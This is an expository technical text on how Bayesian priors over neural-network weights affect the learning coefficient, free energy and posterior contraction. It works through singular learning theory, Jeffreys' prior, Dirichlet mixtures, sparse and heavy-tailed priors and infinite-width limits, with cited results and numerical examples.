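Suppose a network has 10⁹ weights with independent standard normal priors, an ordinary choice, and compare two solutions whose mean squared weights differ by 0.1. The log prior density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared weights, so it is ½ × 10⁹ × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁷ nats lower for the solution with larger weights. This difference stays constant as the number of examples n grows, but with a loss advantage of 0.001 nats per example, that solution would still need about 50 billion examples to make up for it. If the losses were equal, its λ would have to be 1.8 million lower, even at n = 10¹².

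The posterior probability of a region depends on its volume as well as the density. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) makes this explicit by treating a neighbourhood of similar networks as a code for the data. Under a normal prior, the neighbourhood's description length is half its average squared distance from the origin, in units of the prior's variance, minus the log of its volume, plus a term that is the same for every neighbourhood. In 10⁹ dimensions, a region that is 5 per cent wider in every direction has about 5 × 10⁷ nats more log volume, which would cancel the whole difference in density. Comparing two solutions by the norm of their weights alone can therefore give the wrong sign for the constant.

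Scherlis and Belrose also measured the combined quantity for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the probability that a random draw from its initialization distribution would land in the neighbourhood of the trained network, defined as the networks whose predictions differed from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats on average. The estimate was one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or about 8.3 × 10⁸ nats. Estimates of this kind tend to be too low, so the true probability may be higher.

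The volume law roughly divides this number into a contribution from the factor ε^λ and one from the constant. With 31 million weights, λ is at most 15.5 million, so at ε = 0.01 the factor contributes at most 71 million nats. If the law already holds at that tolerance, the constant contributes more than nine tenths of the total. A comparison between two networks involves only the difference between their constants, and much of each may cancel, but a difference of 1 per cent would still be 8 million nats.

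Part of that difference can come from the architecture rather than the prior's density. Scherlis and Belrose find that overfitted networks have smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalize well, so the constant already favours some solutions before anyone adjusts the prior.

Nobody yet has reliable numbers to put into the log-odds formula for large models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that estimates of the local learning coefficient in the Pythia models closely follow how far the models can be compressed, which suggests the estimates measure something real. But it notes that the true coefficients of large transformers are unknown. At n = 10¹², an error of 1,000 in the coefficient λ would change the log-odds by about 27,600 nats.

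### When "weak leverage" is a fair summary

A useful test compares the prior's contribution to C with Δλ log n at the critical sample size. In the first example these were 21 and 671 nats, so it is fair to call the prior's influence weak. In the six-feature network they were 2.75 and 9.6 nats, and the prior visibly moved the switch. With equal losses and a λ gap of ½, the prior dominates at every practical sample size.

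The summary applies to a model of fixed size when the competing solutions differ clearly in loss, or by many units in λ, and the prior favors one over another by tens of nats. In that setting, switching to a moderately different prior usually won't change the conclusions.

It does not work for choosing among solutions that make the same predictions and have nearly the same λ. It is also unreliable for a prior that acts on every weight of a large network, because small preferences add up. A billion-to-one preference spread evenly over 10⁹ weights is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per weight, and a slight change in the width of a normal prior can exceed that. Even then, the prior's contribution stays fixed while the log-likelihood lost to a worse fit grows with the data, unless training uses a regulariser whose penalty also grows with the data.

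## When can a prior change the rate itself?

The bound of log c holds for two priors whose densities stay within a factor c of each other. No such c exists if one density is zero or infinite at an optimal parameter where the other is positive and finite. Such a prior can change λ, and then its effect on the free energy grows with the sample size.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and excess loss w²/2, and the prior density between −1 and 1 is proportional to |w|^p, with p above −1 so that the density has a finite integral. After n data points, most of the posterior lies within about 1/√n of zero. A prior density that is continuous and positive at zero is nearly constant in that region when n is large. The density |w|^p is instead of order n^(−p/2) there, which falls as n grows if p is positive and rises if p is negative. The marginal likelihood is multiplied by this factor, so λ changes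 from ½ to (p + 1)/2. With p = 2, λ is 3/2, as in a regular model with three parameters.

Watanabe therefore assigns λ to the pair of loss and prior. In resolved coordinates, the exponents h_j include powers of u from both the prior and the Jacobian, and λ is still the smallest (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, works out this more general case and shows that multiplying the prior by a smooth positive function changes neither λ nor m. A normal density times |w|^p therefore has the same λ as |w|^p alone. If the prior has zeros, the change of coordinates must resolve them together with those of the loss. Lin's exponents are whole numbers, but the earlier argument with exponential tails works for any h_j above −1.

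The table shows how different priors affect the one-weight model, where s is the distance from the optimum.

| Prior near the optimum | Leading terms that grow with n |
|---|---|
| Point mass at s = 0 | none |
| Density proportional to s^(−1/2) | ¼ log n |
| Density proportional to log(1/s) | ½ log n − log log n |
| Positive, finite density | ½ log n |
| Density proportional to s² | (3/2) log n |
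| Density proportional to e^(−1/s) | 1.5 n^(1/3) |
| No probability for s < 0.1 | 0.005 n |

At a million data points, the listed terms are 6.9 nats for a positive, finite density, 20.7 for s², 150 for e^(−1/s) and 5,000 for the excluded interval. With e^(−1/s), the posterior concentrates at a distance of about n^(−1/3) from the optimum, because moving closer would lower the log prior density more than it would raise the log-likelihood.

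### Zeros and poles on the cross

In a singular model, the location of a zero of the prior matters as well as its order. For the excess loss a²b² on the square, with a prior proportional to |a|^p|b|^q, λ is the smaller of the two ratios (p + 1)/2 and (q + 1)/2. If they are equal, m = 2.

With p = 2 and q = 0, the prior vanishes along the whole arm a = 0. λ stays at ½ because the prior is still positive on the arm b = 0 away from the crossing point, but m drops from 2 to 1. The posterior moves onto the arm b = 0, where its density is proportional to |a|. This density is lowest at the crossing point, where the posterior would concentrate under a uniform prior.

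Raising λ requires suppressing both arms. With p = q = 1, λ = 1 and m = 2. For the regression y = abx used earlier, the marginal likelihood relative to the optimum becomes

Z_n ≈ (2 log n − 0.23)/n.

Its contribution to the free energy is 4.3 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.5 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 1.8 and 4.7 under a uniform prior. The gap between the two priors grows from 2.5 nats to 5.8 over this range, and it continues to grow without limit as n increases.

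Lin proves that λ is the minimum of the local values over the optimal set. A zero in the prior therefore raises λ only if it covers every point where the local value is lowest, whereas a pole at a single point can lower λ. A prior proportional to (a² + b²)^s, which depends only on the distance from the crossing, shows both effects. Setting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u⁴v². The prior contributes a factor of u^(2s) and the Jacobian a factor of u, so the ratio for u is (2s + 2)/4 = (s + 1)/2, while the ratio for v is ½.

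For s between −1 and 0, the density is infinite at the crossing and λ = (s + 1)/2, so λ falls to ¼ when s = −½. For positive s, the density vanishes at the crossing, but λ stays at ½ however large s is, because the arms are unaffected away from the crossing. The prior only removes the logarithmic factor, which came from the region near the crossing.

A zero in the prior can also change which of two solutions the posterior favors. The loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has local learning coefficients of ½ at −1 and ¼ at 1, so the posterior concentrates at 1 if the prior is positive and continuous at both points. If the prior is instead proportional to (w − 1)² near 1, the coefficient there rises to ¾ and the posterior concentrates at −1. More data strengthen this preference, whereas they would eventually overcome any constant prior odds against 1.

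At realistic sample sizes, the zero in the prior may still matter less than a large constant, because it adds only ½ log n to the log-odds, which is 6.9 nats at a million examples.

### Jeffreys' prior

Jeffreys' prior is a well-known prior that vanishes at singularities. Its density is proportional to √(det I(w)), where I(w) is the Fisher information matrix. For the coin, this is proportional to 1/√(w(1 − w)). The prior gives the same distribution over models whatever coordinates we choose for the parameters, which appeals to people who want a prior free of personal opinion. In a singular model, its density is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is degenerate, because the determinant is zero there.

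The network f(x) = a·tanh(bx) shows how fast it vanishes. For small b, the derivatives of f with respect to a and b are approximately

bx − b³x³/3 and a(x − b²x³).

To leading order both are multiples of x, and the determinant measures only how far they are from being proportional. Subtracting b/a times the second from the first does not change the determinant and leaves (2/3)b³x³. The determinant is therefore of order a²b⁶, so Jeffreys' prior behaves like |a||b|³ near the crossing.

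The ratios are now (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for b, so m = 1 and λ = 1, up from ½ under a uniform prior. If the true function is zero, the expected prediction error doubles from 1/(2n) to 1/n, the same as for a regular model with two parameters. The posterior now spreads along the line a = 0, where the output weight is zero, and has little mass near the crossing at a = b = 0.

In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe proves that under Jeffreys' prior λ is at least d/2 whenever the model contains the truth. His proof uses the fact that the prior does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In the resolved coordinates u, he shows that the determinant of the Fisher information matrix supplies enough extra powers of u to offset the singularity's effect on λ. For a network with one hidden layer, he finds exactly λ = d/2 and m = 1, even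 if the true function needs fewer hidden units than the network has.

Jeffreys' prior can make predictions much worse. For 100 tanh units and a true function of zero, λ is 5 under an ordinary prior. With 200 weights, it is at least 100 under Jeffreys' prior, so the expected error is at least 20 times as large when n is large. Watanabe concludes that Jeffreys' prior destroys the advantage of a hierarchical structure. Watanabe also finds that, under an ordinary prior, a layered network can predict better than a regular model even if it cannot represent the truth exactly. The choice between the two priors does not always affect λ. In the tanh network with weights a and b, if both true values are non-zero, Jeffreys' prior is positive at the optimum and λ is 1 under either prior.

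Watanabe considers this prior useful for choosing between models, because superfluous units are penalized in its free energy at the full BIC rate. Suppose 1,000 data points are pure noise, and a statistician compares the small network with a model that has no parameters and always predicts zero. If we ignore sampling noise and use the simplified loss a²b²/2, the uniform prior gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of the empty model. A prior proportional to |a||b|³ gives Z_n ≈ 4/n, which raises the odds to about 250 to 1. This prior makes it easier to detect that the hidden unit is unnecessary because of the same property that worsens the network's predictions.

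Neither prior is neutral in both weight space and function space. As Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) describe in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, treating all weights that compute the same function as one point shrinks the cross to a single point and makes a smooth prior on the weights singular. In the regression y = abx, for example, uniform priors on a and b over [−1, 1] give the slope t = ab a density of ½ log(1/|t|), which is infinite at zero.

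Some networks have no Jeffreys' prior. In the regression y = abx, only the product ab affects the output, so the Fisher determinant is zero at every parameter and the density cannot be normalised. ReLU networks have the same problem because of their rescaling symmetry.

### Mixtures with too many components

In mixture models, a single number in a commonly used prior can determine where the posterior concentrates. A mixture model assumes that each observation comes from one of several components, chosen at random with certain weights. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) describes two ways that a model with more components than the true distribution can still represent it. A surplus component can have weight zero, which leaves its parameters free, or it can duplicate another component, which leaves the division of weight between the two free.

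The usual prior on the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of a_k^(α_k − 1) over the weights a_k. If every α_k is 1, the prior is uniform. An α_k below 1 gives the density a pole at a_k = 0, and an α_k above 1 gives it a zero there.

Rousseau and Mengersen proved in 2011 that the outcome depends on how the α's compare with D/2, where D is the number of parameters in one component. If the largest α is below D/2, the posterior weight of the surplus components goes to zero, whereas if the smallest α is above D/2, two or more components merge and keep non-negligible weights (*Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components*, 2017). Rousseau and Mengersen did not prove what happens when every α equals D/2, but they conjecture that the posterior then has no stable limit, according to *A survey on Bayesian inference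 for Gaussian mixture model* (2021).

Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, derive the same threshold from the learning coefficient, for a model that can be described with dice. Someone picks one of two loaded dice at random, rolls it two or more times and reports how often each face came up. In truth there is only one die, and all its faces are possible. A die with L faces has D = L − 1 free probabilities, and if both mixing weights have the same Dirichlet parameter α,

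λ = D/2 + min(α/2, D/4).

The terms come from the two ways of representing one die with two. In both, the average of the dice has to match the truth, which contributes D/2.

If one die has a weight a near zero, the loss grows like a² and the prior density like a^(α − 1), so the weight adds α/2. If both dice have substantial weight, they must be nearly identical. A small difference between them cancels in the average and affects only the spread of the counts, so the loss grows as the fourth power of that difference, and each of the D directions in which the dice can differ adds ¼. The representation with the smaller total dominates as n grows, and the totals are equal at α = D/2.

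For six-sided dice, D = 5 and the threshold for α is 2.5. With α = 0.1, λ is 2.55, barely above the 2.5 of a model with a single die. A uniform prior gives 3, and any α of 2.5 or more gives 3.75. Raising α further doesn't change λ, because once the dice have merged, the posterior no longer lies where the Dirichlet density vanishes. All of these values are below 5.5, which is half the parameter count.

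The effect of a uniform prior on the weights depends on the model. It empties the surplus component with six-sided dice, but makes the components merge with coins, where D = 1 and the threshold is ½. With three-sided dice, the prior is exactly at the threshold, where m = 2.

Watanabe and Watanabe treat the change at α = D/2 as a phase transition. λ changes continuously with α, but the region of parameter space where the posterior concentrates changes abruptly. Watanabe notes that the parameter sets favoured on either side of such a transition may be far apart.

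On real datasets the transition is gradual. The posterior odds between the two representations grow like a constant times n to the power |α/2 − D/4|. For six-sided dice and a uniform prior, the power of n is about 180 at n = 1,000. With α = 2.4, just below the threshold, it is only 2 even at a million observations, so the constant may well decide the outcome. In a small simulation in *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model*, with a threshold of 0.5 and 300 data points, the posterior on the number of clusters settled on three as α approached 0.5 from above, and stayed there below 0.5.

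Statisticians use the theorem to estimate how many components a dataset needs. They fit a mixture with too many components, set α below the threshold and count the components that still have observations. The threshold rises with the number of parameters per component, so it is easier to stay below it when components are large. Watanabe and Watanabe quote an earlier result for mixtures over M ≥ 3 yes-or-no features. If the feature probabilities have uniform priors, each surplus component adds at most ½ · min(α, M/2) to λ. With 100 features, the threshold is 50. A uniform prior on the weights sets α = 1, so a surplus component adds at most ½ to λ, even though it has 101 parameters.

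### Which priors on network weights have such features?

The usual priors do not change the rate. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) computes λ for networks with polynomial activations under any smooth, strictly positive prior on a bounded region, a class that includes normal and uniform priors. The result depends only on the geometry. The Laplace prior, which corresponds to the lasso penalty, has a kink at zero, but its density there is finite and positive, so it also leaves λ unchanged. Changing the width of any of these priors from one fixed value to another affects only the constant.

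The horseshoe prior, which is designed for sparsity, draws a separate standard deviation for each weight from a half-Cauchy distribution, which has substantial probability both near zero and far from it. Averaging over the standard deviation gives the weight a density that grows like log(1/|w|) near zero. This pole is too weak to change λ, but it does change the log log n term. With independent horseshoe priors on a and b, the free energy on the cross grows like ½ log n − 3 log log n, instead of ½ log n − log log n.

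The prior density has a stronger pole at zero if the variance of each weight has a gamma prior with a shape parameter c below ½. The density near zero is then proportional to |w|^(2c − 1). In the one-weight model, λ falls from ½ to c, so with c = 0.1, λ for a weight that should be zero is a fifth of its value under a normal prior.

The spike-and-slab prior sets each weight to exactly zero with some fixed probability. It is a mixture of ordinary priors, one for each pattern of zeros. Among the patterns that can represent the truth, the one with the smallest λ determines how the free energy grows, and its prior probability adds a constant. Suppose the output weight of each of 100 tanh units is zero with probability ½, independently of the others. If the true function is zero, the pattern with all output weights at zero fits perfectly and has λ = 0. Its prior probability of 2^(−100) adds 69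 nats to the free energy at every sample size. Without the spikes, the free energy's 5 log n term reaches 69 nats at about a million examples.

Many implementations replace the exact spike with a narrow normal distribution, which makes the prior ordinary again, so its effect depends on the sample size. Suppose the prior in the one-weight model is an equal mixture of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001 and a standard normal. Ignoring sampling noise, the weight adds 0.69 nats to the free energy at n = 10,000, 1.04 at a million and 3.0 at a hundred million. With a standard normal prior alone, it adds 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. Up to about a million examples, the posterior is wider than the spike, and the spike behaves like a point mass. Beyond that, the weight's contribution grows as ½ log n again, and the mixture's advantage over the standard normal stops growing.

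The horseshoe is a global-local prior, in which one shared scale pulls all weights towards zero and individual scales let some weights stay large. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen, 2026) points out that posteriors under such priors still give non-negligible probability to small non-zero values. The paper obtains networks that prune their own units by changing the updating rule so that it nearly optimises the individual scales instead of averaging over them.

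All these sparse priors lower the penalty for redundant weights, as the singular geometry already does, whereas Jeffreys' prior raises it. The calculations here hold the network and the prior fixed, but sparse priors often change with the sample size when the network grows.

### Regions with no prior probability

If the prior gives a region of parameters probability zero, so does the posterior, whatever the data. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, but the prior is uniform between 0 and 0.6. The posterior concentrates just below 0.6, and the model loses 0.0216 nats per toss compared with the truth. After a million tosses, the evidence against every value in the allowed range exceeds 21,000 nats, but the posterior still gives no probability to values above 0.6. If the prior had instead spread one billionth of its probability over those values, about 800 tosses, give or take a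 few hundred, would have been enough for the posterior to favor them.

The posterior can still converge to a point where the prior density is zero if the density vanishes only at that point. For example, a prior proportional to |w|^p gives every neighbourhood of zero positive probability, so the posterior still converges to w = 0. The free energy is higher, but the predictions still get closer to the truth with more data.

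Restricting the prior can also change λ even when the prior still covers parameters that give the true distribution. Lin gives the example of the loss xy² near the origin, with x and y non-negative, where λ is 2/3 if the prior covers only points with x ≤ y and 1/2 if it covers only points with y ≤ x. The first restriction removes all of the line y = 0, where the local value of λ is 1/2, except its endpoint at the origin.

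Boundaries of this kind are hard to avoid in networks with rescaling symmetries. Graziani points out that in polynomial networks the set of weights that compute a given function extends to infinity, so it always meets the boundary of a bounded region. If the most degenerate weights in that set lie only on the boundary, λ depends on the boundary's shape.

To exclude a function, a prior has to exclude every setting of the weights that computes it. If the prior excludes only a disc around the crossing point of the cross, the remaining weights on all four arms still compute the zero function, and λ is still ½. To exclude the zero function and functions close to it, the prior has to remove a strip around the whole cross. For the regression y = abx, removing all weights with |ab| below 0.1 takes away a third of the square. If the true slope is zero, the posterior then concentrates where |ab| is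 just above 0.1, and the free energy grows by 0.005 nats per data point. The weights to remove are easy to identify in this example because the optimal set is known exactly. A hard safety constraint on a large network would require knowing every region of weights that produces the unwanted behaviour.

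## What happens when the network grows with the data?

The results so far keep the network fixed while n grows. A second body of theory lets the network grow too. It assumes that a larger dataset justifies a larger network, and that the data come from a smooth, unknown function f₀ that may not be exactly representable by any finite network. The aim is to find how fast the posterior contracts around f₀.

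### The best possible rate

Suppose f₀ takes D inputs and has smoothness β, which roughly means that it has β bounded derivatives. The outputs carry standard normal noise, and the distance between two functions is their root mean squared difference over the inputs. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, review results showing that a network with T active weights can approximate f₀ to within about T^(−β/D), up to logarithmic factors. Estimating T weights from n examples adds a squared error of about T/n. The sum

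T^(−2β/D) + T/n

is smallest, up to a constant, when T = n^(D/(2β+D)). The distance from f₀ is then about

ε_n = n^(−β/(2β+D)).

This is the minimax rate. No method can guarantee a better exponent for every function of smoothness β.

With β = 2 and D = 4, the best T is √n. For a million examples, that means about 1,000 weights and a squared error of about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. A statistician who wrongly assumes β = 4 would use 100 weights, and the approximation error alone would be 0.01. Assuming β = 1 would lead to 10,000 weights and an estimation error of 0.01. That estimation error may be too high, since surplus weights in a singular model often add less error than regular parameters would. Still, the example shows why it matters whether a theorem requires β to be known in advance.

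### Three conditions on the prior

Polson and Ročková adapt their conditions from earlier work by Ghosal and van der Vaart. Let Π be the prior over functions that the prior on the weights induces, and let F_n be a set of networks of limited size. In slightly simplified form, the posterior contracts at rate ε_n if

Π(functions within ε_n of f₀) ≥ exp(−c·n·ε_n²),

Π(functions outside F_n) ≤ exp(−(c + 2)·n·ε_n²),

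log(number of balls of radius ε_n/36 needed to cover F_n) ≤ n·ε_n².

The first line is the prior-mass condition. Functions within ε_n of the true function f₀ have a log likelihood at most about nε_n² below that of f₀. Averaging the likelihood over them shows that the marginal likelihood is at least about exp(−(c + 1)nε_n²) times the likelihood of f₀.

The second condition keeps the contribution of overly complex networks small compared with that amount. For any fixed function, the likelihood relative to f₀ has an expected value of one, so networks outside F_n add, on average, only their prior probability to the marginal likelihood. That probability is smaller than the total by a factor of exp(nε_n²).

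The third condition concerns the networks inside F_n that are far from f₀. It limits how many distinguishable functions F_n contains, so that statistical tests can rule out all the distant ones together.

### Prior mass and the learning coefficient

The prior-mass condition concerns the same volume that defines λ. With standard normal noise, the excess loss K is half the squared distance, so the condition reads

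V(ε_n²/2) ≥ exp(−c·n·ε_n²).

In a fixed model that contains the truth and has m = 1, −log V(ε_n²/2) is about λ log(1/ε_n²). Choosing ε_n² = (λ log n)/n satisfies the condition and makes nε_n² equal to λ log n, the growing term of the free energy. Watanabe's exact calculation gives an expected loss of λ/n, so the rate from the general argument is too large by a factor of order log n.

When the network grows with the data, nε_n² is at least n^(D/(2β+D)). In the example with β = 2 and D = 4, this lower bound is 1,000 nats at a million examples, compared with λ log n = 69 nats for a fixed model with λ = 5.

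Polson and Ročková bound the prior mass near f₀ from below without using singular geometry. They pick one sparse network close to f₀, with s non-zero weights, and count only networks with the same non-zero positions and nearly the same weights. Under a uniform prior on [−1, 1], each weight lies within δ of its target with probability about δ. The prior mass is therefore at least δ^s divided by the number of possible patterns of non-zero positions, where δ is ε_n divided by a factor that depends on the network's size. Written in terms of the loss, the exponent is s/2, which is the value of λ for a regular model with s parameters. Other weight settings that give nearly the same function can only add to this mass, so the bound holds but may be far too low.

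### Sparse networks

Polson and Ročková use a spike-and-slab prior in which the non-zero weights are uniform on [−1, 1] and all patterns with the same number of non-zero weights are equally likely. The network has about log n layers. If β is known and less than D, they can set the width and the number of non-zero weights in advance, and the posterior contracts at the minimax rate times a power of log n.

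Their second theorem removes the need to know β by putting priors on the width and on the number of non-zero weights s. The prior probability of s falls exponentially as s grows, fast enough to meet the condition on complex networks. The rate stays the same, and the posterior probability of using more than the optimal order of units and connections goes to zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) shows that the same rate holds if the last layer is fully connected.

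Here the prior on network size replaces the knowledge of β that the first theorem required. This makes computation harder, because a sampler has to search over patterns of zeros.

### Ordinary priors on fully connected networks

Practitioners usually give every weight an independent normal prior. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (Kong and Kim, 2024) reports that no earlier theorem established near-minimax rates for this prior. The known fully connected approximations of f₀ allowed weights to grow with n, and a normal prior gives large weights very little density.

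When β = 1 and D = 1, the older bound lets weights grow to about n^(1/3). Under a standard normal prior, a single weight of that size lowers the log density by about ½·n^(2/3) nats, while the prior-mass condition allows a total reduction of only n^(1/3) times logarithmic factors. Under a Cauchy prior, whose density falls like 1/w², the same weight lowers it by only about ⅔ log n. Earlier theorems for fully connected networks therefore used heavy-tailed priors, or uniform priors on a range that widens with n.

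Kong and Kim prove that networks with bounded weights can approximate f₀ equally well. Their proof relies partly on the rescaling symmetry that makes ReLU networks singular. Dividing the first layer's weights by 2²⁰, about a million, and doubling the weights of 20 later layers leaves the function unchanged if the biases are rescaled to match. Large weights in one layer can thus be replaced by moderate weights in many. The prior-mass condition requires only one of these equivalent settings to lie where the prior density is high enough, so this redundancy helps the normal prior satisfy it.

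The assumption about the prior is mild. For every bound κ, there must be a positive number δ, the same for networks of all sizes, such that the joint density of the T weights is at least δ^T wherever all weights lie between −κ and κ. For independent standard normal weights and κ = 3, δ is 0.0044, so −log δ is 5.4 nats per weight. T grows like n^(D/(2β+D)) log n, so the total over all T weights fits within nε_n². Independent Laplace priors, many hierarchical priors and suitably bounded correlated normal priors also satisfy the assumption. A uniform prior on [−1, 1] does not, because its density is zero when any weight is outside that interval.

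All the qualifying priors have the same guaranteed rate, so choosing a Laplace prior over a normal one does not change its exponent. The width does matter, and Kong and Kim's first theorem uses β to set it. To avoid needing β, they put a prior on the width r, proportional to exp(−(log n)⁵r²). This recovers the rate, but only for extremely large n. At a million examples, (log n)⁵ is about 500,000. Going from one unit per layer to two then lowers the log prior by 1.5 million nats, so the wider network would have to fit better by 1.5 nats per example to offset this penalty.

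The logarithmic factors in the rate are also large. In the example with β = 2 and D = 4, the first theorem multiplies the squared error of 0.001 by more than (log n)⁴, or about 36,000. This exceeds the largest possible squared error for a function between −1 and 1. The theorem shows how the error eventually scales but gives no useful bound at this sample size.

### Heavy-tailed weights

Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, avoid both exact zeros and a prior on the width. Every hidden layer has about √n units, there are slightly more than log n layers, and each weight is a heavy-tailed random number, for instance Cauchy, multiplied by a tiny scale:

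σ = exp(−(log n)^(2(1+δ))), for a small positive δ.

With δ close to zero and a million examples, the network has about 13 million weights, and σ is about 10^(−83). Almost all weights are negligible under the prior. A weight near 1 incurs a log-density penalty of about 192 nats under a Cauchy distribution with scale σ, compared with more than 10^165 nats under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The Cauchy distribution's heavy tail therefore lets the network use the few weights that the function needs, and their penalty grows like (log n)², slower than any power of n.

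This prior adapts to β and to hidden structure in f₀. Suppose a function of 100 inputs is built by composing functions of two variables, each with β = 2. A method that ignores this structure has ε_n = n^(−2/104), which is 0.77 at a million examples. The rate for two-variable functions is n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 at the same sample size. Castillo and Egels obtain the faster rate, up to logarithmic factors, without specifying the smoothness or the number of variables each function uses. They prove a similar result for inputs that lie on a low-dimensional surface, using a network of width n instead of √n.

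Most of Castillo and Egels's theorems concern a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α below one and so gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, whereas a cold posterior gives the data more. Tempering simplifies the proof. For a function far from the true one, the expected value of the likelihood ratio raised to the power α shrinks exponentially with n, but at α = 1 it stays at one. With tempering, the prior-mass condition is therefore sufficient without the other two. Castillo and Egels say they temper mainly for technical reasons, and they also give a result for the ordinary posterior under a modified prior. Their main rates also hold for a simpler approximation to the posterior that treats all weights as independent.

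The table compares what the theorems require. They also use a bound on the size of f₀, but Castillo and Egels need it only to state the rate as a distance between functions.

| Theorem | Prior on the weights | Width, up to constants | Must β be known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polson and Ročková, fixed size | Zero or uniform on [−1, 1] | n^(D/(2β+D))/log n | Yes |
| Polson and Ročková, random size | Zero or uniform on [−1, 1] | Has its own prior | No |
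| Kong and Kim, fixed width | Density at least δ^T | n^(D/(4β+2D)) | Yes |
| Kong and Kim, random width | Density at least δ^T | Has a prior that depends on n | No |
| Castillo and Egels | Heavy-tailed, scale shrinking with n | √n | No |

### Why the prior's contribution is no longer constant

The prior term is constant only if the number of weights and the prior stay the same as n grows, and here both change. If the number of weights T is √n, the 0.69 nats per weight from halving the standard deviation of normal priors add up to 690 nats at a million examples and 69,000 at ten billion. The earlier bound of log c still holds at each n, but c now depends on n.

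The difference in log likelihood between f₀ and functions more than ε_n away also grows, at least as fast as T. A fixed change in the width of a normal prior can therefore change the constant in front of the rate but not the exponent. Larger changes can have a greater effect. For example, keeping Castillo and Egels' tiny scale but replacing the heavy tails with normal ones penalizes any weight of ordinary size more than the likelihood can offset.

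Their prior also has to be replaced as data arrive. As the number of examples grows from one million to two million, σ falls from about 10^(−83) to 10^(−91) and the network gets wider. In Bayesian updating, by contrast, a learner keeps the same prior as data are added.

The fixed-model formula is also more precise than the contraction theorems, because it gives the free energy down to terms of constant order. The theorems give upper bounds only up to constants and powers of log n, so two priors with the same proven rate may still perform very differently. A company that trains larger networks on larger datasets is closer to the growing setting, though it need not follow any of these recipes for width and scale.

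### When the truth can be anywhere

Even when neither the network nor the dataset grows, the prior can also matter if estimators are judged by their worst-case error over all possible truths. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) studies the estimation of p unknown means from one noisy measurement of each. Its prior on the vector of means is the distribution of a deep ReLU network's output at a fixed input, excluding outputs of exactly zero. Using the measurements themselves as the estimates gives an expected squared error of p, whatever the true means are. No estimator has a lower worst-case error, so an estimator is minimax if its expected squared error never exceeds p.

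With normal weights of fixed variance, the Bayesian estimate is not minimax for p ≥ 3. It pulls the measurements towards zero, which helps when the true means are small, but the pull weakens too slowly as the measurements grow. With three layers of weights, the pull decreases no faster than in inverse proportion to the cube root of the measurement vector's length. When the true means are far from zero, the resulting bias raises the expected error above p.

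Coulson and Wells fix this by putting a heavy-tailed hyperprior, a Beta-prime distribution, on the variance of the network's output. The pull is then inversely proportional to the length. At p = 5 and a length of 100, the estimate moves by only about 0.06. For p ≥ 5, they prove that this estimator is minimax and admissible, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Whether the procedure is minimax depends on the hyperprior. They do not claim that the fixed-variance estimator is inadmissible, and Bayesian estimators with proper priors are usually admissible.

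In the simulations, the fixed-variance estimator's expected error for distant truths is noticeably above the limit of 5 when p = 5, but the excess is small for p = 50 and p = 100. A heavy-tailed prior does not guarantee a low error either. The horseshoe estimator has an expected error of about 130 for p = 100 when all the means are non-zero, although it can do better than the Beta-prime estimator when few means are non-zero.

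These results are compatible with a bounded prior term for each fixed truth. The bound depends on the prior density at the truth, which can be arbitrarily small if the truth can lie arbitrarily far away.

### Infinitely wide networks

Another limit keeps the dataset fixed and lets the width go to infinity. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) traces this work back to Radford Neal, who showed that a network with one hidden layer and independent normal weights converges to a Gaussian process as its width grows. Others later extended the result to deep networks.

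The reason is the central limit theorem. To keep the output finite as the network widens, the variance of each output weight has to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of hidden units. With 10,000 hidden units, each one typically contributes about a hundredth of the output's standard deviation. The output is the sum of these contributions, so it is nearly normal. The activation function, the depth and the prior variances determine the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. That covariance controls how the network generalises from the training examples, and in the infinite-width limit the data do not change it.

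Apollonio and colleagues list the drawbacks of this prior. The hidden units do not come to represent features of the data, and different outputs of the same network become independent, so examples of one output give no information about another. Using non-normal weights does not solve the second problem if they are still independent. Trained networks also tend to have dependent, heavy-tailed weights.

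A different weight prior can lead to a different process. If all weights leaving a hidden unit share one random variance, some units can keep a large influence at any width. Under suitable conditions, the limit is then a mixture of Gaussian processes, meaning a Gaussian process whose covariance is itself random. The outputs depend on each other through the shared covariance, and the data can change how probable each covariance is. Apollonio and colleagues identify the limiting posterior for normal noise, provided the random covariance matrix is invertible. They also cite a result that the posterior converges to a Student-t process when the weights are normal and the variance of both the last layer and the noise has an inverse-gamma prior.

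## What does a prior over weights say about behaviour?

People who design a learning system usually have opinions about what it should do, but few about its individual weights. Bayes' rule requires a prior on the weights, and Watanabe's argument, outlined at the start, is that designers cannot derive one from their opinions in a singular model.

According to that argument, the parameters of a non-identifiable model have no concrete meaning, so knowledge about the data cannot determine a prior on them, and statisticians therefore have to judge the prior as part of the model.

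### Does a single weight mean anything?

ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry, so the size of a weight into a unit is by itself no evidence of how much the unit contributes. Watanabe adds that one cannot tell from the trained weights whether the model learned what its designer intended.

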